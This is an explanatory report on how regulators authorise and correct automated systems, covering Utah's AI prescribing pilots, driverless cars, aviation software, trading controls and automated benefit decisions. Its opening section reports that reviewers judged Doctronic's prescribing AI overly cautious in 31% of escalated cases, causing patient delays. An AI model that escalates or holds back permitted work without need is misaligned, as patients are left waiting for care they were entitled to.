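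The 97% figure is biased in the system's favour, because only the disagreements got a second opinion. A second physician might also have objected to some renewals that the first one approved. Both physicians worked from information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask about a symptom. The figure also measures agreement with physicians rather than health outcomes, so a case would count as a success even if the AI and the physician were both wrong about a drug's long-term effects.

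The AI more often erred by being too cautious. It sent the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers called 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more requests. That would reduce delays for patients but make the early results a poorer guide to the system's later performance.

An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the AI's disagreements with its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Because a physician approved every prescription, the lack of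 incidents mainly shows that the AI and the physician together are safe.

In April, the state's medical licensing board demanded that the pilot stop immediately, complaining that the board had learned of it only after launch. Officials kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group. When Fierce Healthcare reported the results, the pilot was still in its first phase and the state had begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on a 10% sample of cases, much looser than the review of every decision for 1,000 patients set out in the agreement. If that is now the plan, the state has given up most of the information the second phase was supposed to produce.

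### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah also let an AI issue first prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the state's agreement with Nolla Health, which the company calls the first of its kind in the country. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical acne treatments, and its supervision follows the same pattern as Doctronic's, with smaller numbers.

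| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a first prescription |
| Drugs | 192 on the original list | A short list of topical acne treatments |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
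| Initial term | 12 months from signing | 12 months from launch |

(Whether 100 or 500 patients are enough to reveal a rare error is a question of statistics that applies to any staged permission.)

Nolla's AI has the harder task because it has to diagnose the patient, whereas Doctronic's can rely on an earlier clinician's diagnosis. But Nolla's drugs are much safer. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can usually see it within days and stop using it. A mistaken diagnosis could take longer to come to light, and some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, so questions are still necessary even with a short list of drugs. Reviewing decisions afterwards still makes sense here, because a physician who spots a mistake a few days later can correct most of it. That reasoning doesn't apply to apixaban, but Doctronic's proposal moves all of its drugs into retrospective review at the same point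 and sets no deadline for the review.

Utah also appears to have learned from the first contract. Doctronic's 12 months started at signing, so more than two had passed before launch. According to the memorandum of May 2026, the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Such terms could leave an injured patient with little or nothing, and the state proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for the pilot. For Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids such disclaimers from the start and requires the company to submit its terms for review before launch.

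By 9 October, Utah also had pilots with Legion and August AI, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports.

### When errors surface after clearance

Recalls give some indication of how soon problems appear in cleared devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records. Of 950 devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 had been recalled, a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

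The figure of 43% overstates how soon recalls come over a device's whole life, because the number of authorisations had been rising and a device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time the study ended. The study also omits faults that nobody traced to a device, so the 890 devices without a recall include good products and perhaps some bad ones. Many recalls are software corrections that leave the product in use, and some may have had nothing to do with the AI.

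The link between recalls and missing validation is more useful to a regulator, although it doesn't prove that trials would have prevented the recalls. If many faults appear within months of ordinary use, a modest clinical study before clearance could have found some of them while few patients were involved. Under the 510(k) route, the first customers often find these faults instead.

Newer reporting shows how hard it is to attribute harm. In February 2026, Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker had added AI. The FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries since the change, up from fewer than ten before it. Such reports are unconfirmed and don't establish a cause. More use or more attention could explain part of the rise. A surgeon notices an injury in the operating theatre at once, but whether the software had contributed was still in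 dispute years later.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has used a sandbox called the AI Airlock to study this kind of problem. In December 2024, it selected five technologies for the first round, including software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and a platform that monitors other AI systems in hospitals. The regulator found that waiting for users to report incidents isn't enough for AI, because performance can drift without any obvious failure as patients, equipment or clinical practice change. It also found that checking generated text for invented findings requires clinical judgment as well as automatic scores. These findings are about method and come from a handful of products, and they don't show how often such errors occur.

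### Approving drugs on early markers

Drug regulators have dealt with slow evidence for much longer. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can allow a drug for a serious condition based on an early marker, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial, and the agency can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Irreversibility is a reason for earlier approval here, because some patients would die before the final results arrived. The law expressly allows approval based on effects that doctors can measure before "irreversible morbidity or mortality".

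The FDA has been slow to withdraw drugs that fail confirmatory trials. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In 2022, Congress responded to such delays by letting the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

How often an AI agrees with a physician is an early marker too. It is quick to measure and probably related to patients' health, but Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't require a later trial to test whether Doctronic's patients do as well as those who renew prescriptions through a clinic. The state can end the pilot far faster than the FDA ended sales of Makena, but it is less clear what evidence would lead it to do so.

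## Authorising AI in vehicles, aircraft and trading

Errors in driving, flying and trading usually surface much faster than errors in prescribing. Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, but deaths in road and air accidents cannot be reversed, so regulators in these fields mainly try to prevent errors or stop them quickly.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. A company that wants to run driverless cars works through three permits:

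- **Testing with a driver.** A person sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the software, and can take over immediately. The permit lasts two years and is renewable.
- **Testing without a driver.** The company must first complete 50,000 miles with a driver. Members of the public may ride, but only for free.
- **Deployment.** The company must complete another 50,000 miles without a driver, covering the conditions in which the cars will operate. The permit has no expiry date.

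Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company also describes its safety case. The testing rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Authorisation has to depend mainly on the safety argument, because a 50,000-mile test reveals only common faults. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a system as dangerous as an average driver would almost certainly finish the test without killing anyone.

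The California DMV's deployment rules, in the companion *Order to Adopt*, require a company to prove that it can pay $5 million in damages, the amount set by state law. The company must also certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared, such as particular roads or weather. The rules include no test of whether the harm a car might do could be undone.

A company that wants to widen the approved operating conditions for its self-driving vehicles needs a new approval, an updated safety case and normally another 25,000 test miles. These requirements apply to new areas, road types, hours and vehicle models, and to speed increases of more than 15 miles per hour. The listed changes don't include new software versions, whereas the FDA requires either a new application or a plan approved in advance for a significant software change.

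Once the cars are in service, the company owes the DMV several kinds of data:

- crash reports, on the federal timetable
- quarterly figures for miles driven and for driverless cars that got stuck
- police notices of traffic violations, within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks them urgent
- a copy of any federal safety-defect report, on the day the company files it

Near misses are harder for the DMV to see. An applicant must report hard-braking events from the previous year, but the regular reports for deployed cars don't include them. The DMV has also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which counted every time a test driver switched the software off. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports mixed real failures with routine caution and gave little insight into safety. The criticism is fair, because a careful test driver could make a car look less safe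 than it was.

### The Cruise case

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

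Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning and met the DMV that day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide.

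Cruise disputed the DMV's account. A law firm it hired concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise had described the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

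The crash surfaced within seconds. The more important error was that the car had moved with a person underneath it. That took less than a day to reach the company and up to 11 days to reach the regulator, the DMV, which then took another 11 days to act. For most of that time, Cruise's other cars were still carrying passengers with software that could make the same mistake. The time an error takes to surface therefore depends on who has to act. A company that can ground its own fleet may know almost at once, while a regulator may know only what the company chooses to show it.

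Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can immediately suspend a company's permit for misrepresenting safety information, as it already could in 2023. It can also demand video and software details about specific incidents. Every deployed car must carry a recorder, but the recorder only has to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The dragging happened after the collision, so a recorder that met the minimum could have missed it.

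### A recall that didn't settle the problem

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has recalled vehicles several times. Its recall over highway construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, gives the history of that recall up to June. Potter gives the dates of later events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

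| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has interim measures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
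| 16–29 June | All affected cars receive new software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure near Burlingame, California |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

Waymo decided to restrict freeway driving one day after the May incidents, but it took 42 days to get new software into every car, or 79 days counting from the first incident in Phoenix. The restriction was quick because Waymo owns all the cars and can change where they drive without a garage visit. For a separate fault, NHTSA records that Waymo had also tightened weather limits and updated the maps on all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent remedy.

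In 2025, Waymo took 56 days to fix a software fault that led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on while its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September, within days of the software's wide rollout, and finished updating 3,067 vehicles on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The report mentions no restriction on the cars in the meantime, although a child crossing in front of a bus would have been at risk.

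The DMV can immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. That power is less useful when a company can update its whole fleet remotely. Waymo filed the school bus recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after updating the last car, so there were no cars left to suspend. NHTSA received the construction-zone recall on 17 June, when the update was already under way.

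The November incidents also show a problem with treating a recall as finished once every car has the update. The incursion near Burlingame came more than four months after the cars returned to freeways. It isn't clear whether the software failed in the same way as before, but the remedy evidently didn't keep the cars out of construction zones.

### Narrowing a permit

The DMV closed freeways to Waymo's driverless cars but let them keep serving city streets, though it could have suspended the company's whole permit. It used a power to restrict a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or to require a person in the car. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order also covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing. The company therefore can't continue the same trips as tests. It can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the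 wheel, which in effect returns it to the earliest permit stage for that type of road.

The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". The rules define this as a substantial likelihood that someone may suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury may get worse, if operations continue until an investigation is complete. This comes closer to a reversibility test than anything in the application rules, because it lets the DMV act before it has all the facts when waiting could lead to a severe injury. In this case, it acted six days after an incident that, according to Waymo, involved no collision or injury.

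KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California DMV cited repeated incursions despite earlier restrictions and fixes. To resume freeway driving in California, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other difficult conditions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

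### Federal and British rules

US federal law has no equivalent of California's permits and largely leaves states to decide whether a driverless car needs permission before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, report serious crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA within five days, and recall vehicles with safety defects. NHTSA can exempt unusual designs from some standards.

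Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Ministers can also order a company to make good certain losses that its vehicles cause, whereas California leaves this to insurers and courts. In 2025, the government said it would put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

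### Aircraft: more severe failures need more assurance

Under US and European rules for large aeroplanes, designers place each possible failure in a severity class based on the worst it could do. The class determines how rare the failure must be and influences how rigorously designers must develop any software involved. DO-178C, the industry standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, has five levels of rigour.

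| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
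| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

A failure rate of one in a billion flight hours is too low to confirm by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware by combining the failure rates of its parts. They don't assign probabilities to software mistakes, so DO-178C sets requirements for writing and checking the software. At Level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The aircraft rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so critical systems have backups.

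Regulatory gates depend on classifying the severity of a failure correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, a conventional flight-control program on its 737 MAX, as only "major" in normal flight, partly because it expected pilots to respond within seconds. The program relied on a single sensor at a time. Nine days after a crash in October 2018, the US regulator issued an emergency order with instructions only on how pilots should respond. Regulators did not ground the fleet before a second crash in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

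Machine learning fits this system badly. DO-178C expects engineers to trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for each parameter in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed additional guidance, which classifies AI by how much control the human user keeps:

- **Level 1:** the AI provides information or suggestions, and a person decides.
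- **Level 2A:** the AI carries out decisions under a person's direction, and that person can override all of them.
- **Level 2B:** the AI decides and acts under supervision, and the person steps in when needed.
- **Level 3A:** the AI acts on its own, and a person steps in only when alerted.
- **Level 3B:** nobody supervises the AI during operation.

EASA expects more assurance when the AI level is higher or a failure would be more severe. Its 2024 guidance and the detailed specifications it proposed in November 2025 both cover Levels 1 and 2.

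Neither scale treats reversibility as a separate factor. Permanent harm counts indirectly, because deaths put a failure in a higher severity class. The AI levels depend on whether a person can intervene, not on how much time they have to correct the result. The crew may have half an hour to change course if an AI proposes the wrong diversion airport, but only a second or two if it makes a wrong control input just before landing. Both systems could be at Level 2B, so the severity class has to account for the difference in time.

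### Trading: limits, kill switches and cancelled trades

A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone can react, so regulators require automatic limits. These rules apply whether or not the program uses AI. The US Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks wrong. EU rules require similar checks, including a cap on how many messages a program may send. They also require firms to monitor trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem.

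EU firms must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The US rule doesn't specify one, though exchanges offer them. Before launching a new algorithm, an EU firm must also set limits on how many instruments and venues it will trade and how large its orders and positions may become. This makes the kind of small-scale release discussed earlier a routine regulatory requirement.

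A kill switch can't undo a trade that another firm has already accepted, but an exchange sometimes can. EU exchanges must be able to cancel, change or correct trades in exceptional cases, and US exchanges can cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous". The US test compares a trade's price with a reference price, usually the last one before the problem. In 2012, the threshold for a single stock during normal hours was 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares up to $50 and 3% above that. If a fault affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold rose to 30%. A firm generally had to request a review within 30 minutes.

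The rule is narrow because every cancellation takes a trade away from someone else. If a fund buys shares from a faulty program at a fair price and then resells them, cancelling the purchase would leave the fund owing shares it no longer has. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, exchanges decided to cancel trades more than 60% away from earlier prices, a cutoff that traders couldn't have known in advance. The exchanges then adopted fixed thresholds. Price bands now prevent most extreme trades during normal hours, so US exchanges have less need to cancel trades.

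### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost about $440 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later put the loss at more than $460 million.

Knight had installed new code for routing orders on seven of its eight servers, but not the eighth. The new code reused an old signal, and on the eighth server that signal activated a function Knight had stopped using years before. The function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. The system made about four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

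Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but they weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Returning to an earlier version is usually the cautious choice, but here it activated the old function on those servers too.

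Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. The other trades stood, and the SEC's chair reportedly refused Knight's request for wider cancellation. The cancellation rule covered only mistakes in price, and most of Knight's trades had been made near normal prices but in the wrong quantity. Investors rescued the firm within a week, and it later merged with a rival. In 2013, in its first case under the Market Access Rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million because Knight's controls hadn't stopped the orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block them.

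### What regulators require when repair is impossible

California, the aviation authorities and the market regulators each substitute something different for repair.

| | Driverless cars in California | Large aircraft | Automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test miles and a safety case | Development and testing that become stricter with severity | Testing and preset limits |
| During use | Declared roads, areas and conditions | Backup systems and human control | Automatic blocks on unusual orders |
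| To stop further harm | Restricting or suspending the permit | Grounding the fleet | Kill switch and trading halts |
| To repair harm | Damages | Damages | Cancellation of some trades; otherwise the firm bears the loss |

Trading firms can operate with less proof in advance because a limit on orders also limits the loss, most of which falls on the firm that made the mistake. Cars and aircraft have no equivalent limit, since even one car on one road can kill someone. Restricting the fleet reduces the number of possible victims but not how badly each could be hurt.

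California requires much less evidence than aviation regulators do, although a fatal crash is equally permanent in both domains. This is partly because one aircraft failure can kill hundreds of people, and partly because the alternative to a driverless car is usually a human driver, and human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Potter notes that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, requiring a billion miles of testing before deployment would also cause deaths, which are just as irreversible. The argument is weaker for a specific fault that engineers can isolate. A good average safety record doesn't protect a road crew working behind the cones, but the DMV could protect them by barring the cars from freeways while leaving the rest of the service running.

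## Automated decisions on benefits, credit and jobs

Errors in decisions on benefits, credit and jobs usually surface much more slowly than crashes or trading losses, because each person affected sees only their own result. Public authorities in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people during the 2010s, and each took more than three years to admit it.

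### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. In many cases no employee looked at the decision. A fraud finding carried a penalty of 400% on top of repayment. The system also searched six years of older claims, as far back as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. State records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that the system failed to import some data, so its fraud accusations were often based on incomplete information.

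Claimants and their lawyers were the first to notice that Michigan's automated unemployment system was making false fraud accusations, and one lawyer sued the state in 2015. In February 2016, the state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, as reported in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Two months later, the auditor found that the agency hadn't properly notified people it accused in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. A review released in December 2016 found an error rate of 93% in about 22,000 cases decided by computer alone. The official responsible apologised in January 2017, according to Associated Press' *State apologizes for fraud fiasco, wants to reduce penalties* (2017).

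The state then reviewed all unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

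Together these come to about 44,100 wrong findings, or roughly 2,000 a month. Most of the people affected had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so they may have owed a repayment but not the penalty.

The agency had little financial reason to look for the fault, because penalties from wrong accusations counted as income. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and the Small Business Association of Michigan says people have connected this rise to MiDAS.

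Michigan refunded $20.8 million and, in 2022, settled the 2015 lawsuit for another $20 million. By then some claimants had gone through bankruptcy. Others had lost the right to sue, because state law required them to give notice of a claim within six months. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2019 that this period began on the day the agency took their money, and one of the three named claimants had missed the deadline.

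### Robodebt

Australia's federal government began the scheme now known as Robodebt in July 2015 and automated most of it the following year. The scheme took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then was out of work and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden income for six months. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

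Recipients and welfare groups were complaining publicly by the end of 2016. In March 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it continued the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite the ruling. The government didn't concede the point until November 2019, in a court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need new legislation.

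The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Two mothers told the royal commission that their sons had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

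### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model was trained on past claims, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials made the decisions themselves and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

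Parents and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed a pattern in 2014 because many of the affected families used the same childcare agency. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Most appeals failed because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing recoveries until October 2019. In June 2019, the government admitted that it had wronged about 300 parents in one investigation. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry found injustice on a much larger scale.

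The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. Child protection services had placed more than 1,000 of their children outside the home, though it is disputed how many of those placements the debts caused.

| Case | First use | Official admission | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | October 2013 | January 2017 | 3 years 3 months |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
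| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | June 2019 for one group; January 2021 more widely | About 6 years; 7 to 8 years |

These delays reflect both slow discovery and reluctance to act. Senior Australian officials had a legal warning about Robodebt's central flaw before the first letters went out, years before anyone admitted it.

All three systems were much simpler than current AI. MiDAS and Robodebt applied rules that people had written, and the Dutch model only ranked claims for checking. But most of the delay arose because each person knew only their own case and had to prove their innocence to an authority that was collecting money from them. Both would still be true if a more capable model made the decisions.

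Errors in a learned model could take even longer to discover. Once lawyers understood income averaging, they needed only a page of arithmetic to show why it was wrong for everyone with irregular work, but a learned model may fail different people for different reasons. However, an agency can test such a model on thousands of settled cases before launch.

### US federal agencies: conditions before use

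As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) set out the current federal conditions in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services such as credit, housing or employment.

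Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer who wasn't involved in development must comment on the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It must stop any use that doesn't comply. Friedler and Selbst (2025) stress in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the Trump administration kept the Biden administration's requirement to comply or stop.

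Memorandum M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to estimate how long errors would stay hidden or whether the agency could repair them. The Biden version required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, but M-25-21's list of minimum practices omits this. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant can't enforce it.

The memorandum's definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only human-defined rules. Income averaging is such a rule, so the memorandum would probably not cover a federal system like Robodebt.

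Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. They had reported 3,611 uses of AI in a 2025 inventory, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment, so the gate had some effect. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the conditions. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses.

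In August 2026, the government's personnel office encouraged more reclassification of AI uses as not high-impact. It advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). An AI summary or recommendation could then influence who gets a job without anyone testing the system first.

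M-25-21 was still the governing memorandum that autumn, but some departments had loosened their own rules. A new Department of Homeland Security directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes a critic who objects that such a waiver has no expiry date. M-25-21 requires a written risk assessment and yearly recertification for waivers.

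### Colorado: mostly remedies afterwards

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring impact assessments and risk management for AI used in important decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), dropped those duties and applies from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services.

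Before using such software, the organisation's main duty is to give notice that it does so, which can be a prominent public posting. Nobody has to approve the system or show that it works. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have the decision reconsidered by a trained reviewer who has the power to change it.

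The explanation could help errors surface sooner, because a refused applicant would at least learn that software was involved, but each explanation covers only one person's case. The statute also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so a system like MiDAS might fall outside it, depending on how courts and the attorney general read the exclusion.

Organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision. In all three historical cases, the official admission came later than that, so an organisation following the minimum could have deleted its earliest records before anyone looked for them.

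Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw considers this too vague to plan around and asks for a grace period of at least a year.

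### Europe: the right to contest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and this condition must be met before use. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must also provide remedies afterwards by letting the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

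The word "solely" excludes many systems. The Dutch authority's staff made the final decisions, so Article 22 would have offered those parents little even if it had applied from the start. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In 2025, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result.

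The UK has moved the other way, replacing a general prohibition on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards in its 2025 data law, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person has some involvement. Only 2% of financial firms' uses of automated decision-making are fully autonomous.

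| Rule | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Testing, impact assessment and signed acceptance of risk | Monitoring, appeals when appropriate, and ending non-compliant use |
| Colorado's law | Notice that the organisation uses the software | Explanation, data correction and human review |
| Article 22 | A permitted ground for a solely automated decision | Human intervention and a right to contest |

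### Does an appeal make a decision reversible?

Appeals can leave most wrong decisions uncorrected, though organisations often treat the possibility of an appeal as proof that people can undo a decision. Michigan provides an unusually good test because the state later reviewed the cases of people who hadn't appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. If claimants won 92% of them, as the auditor's figure suggests, appeals corrected about 4,600 wrong findings. The review corrected almost ten times as many.

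People might fail to appeal because they know the decision is right. That explains little here, since about 70% of the findings that nobody appealed were also wrong. (The state reviewed its own work under political pressure, and the auditor may have looked at a different set of appeals, so the comparison is approximate.)

The health research organisation KFF found that patients in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans, appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise treatment in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that patients appealed. Probably more than a few of the other refusals were also wrong, though the high reversal rate doesn't show that most were.

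People may not know there is anything to contest in a credit decision. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 people check their credit reports with expert help, and about one in five got an error corrected. Job applicants have even less information, and few receive enough rejections to suspect a common cause. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, had received more than 100 rejections from employers that he says used its screening tools.

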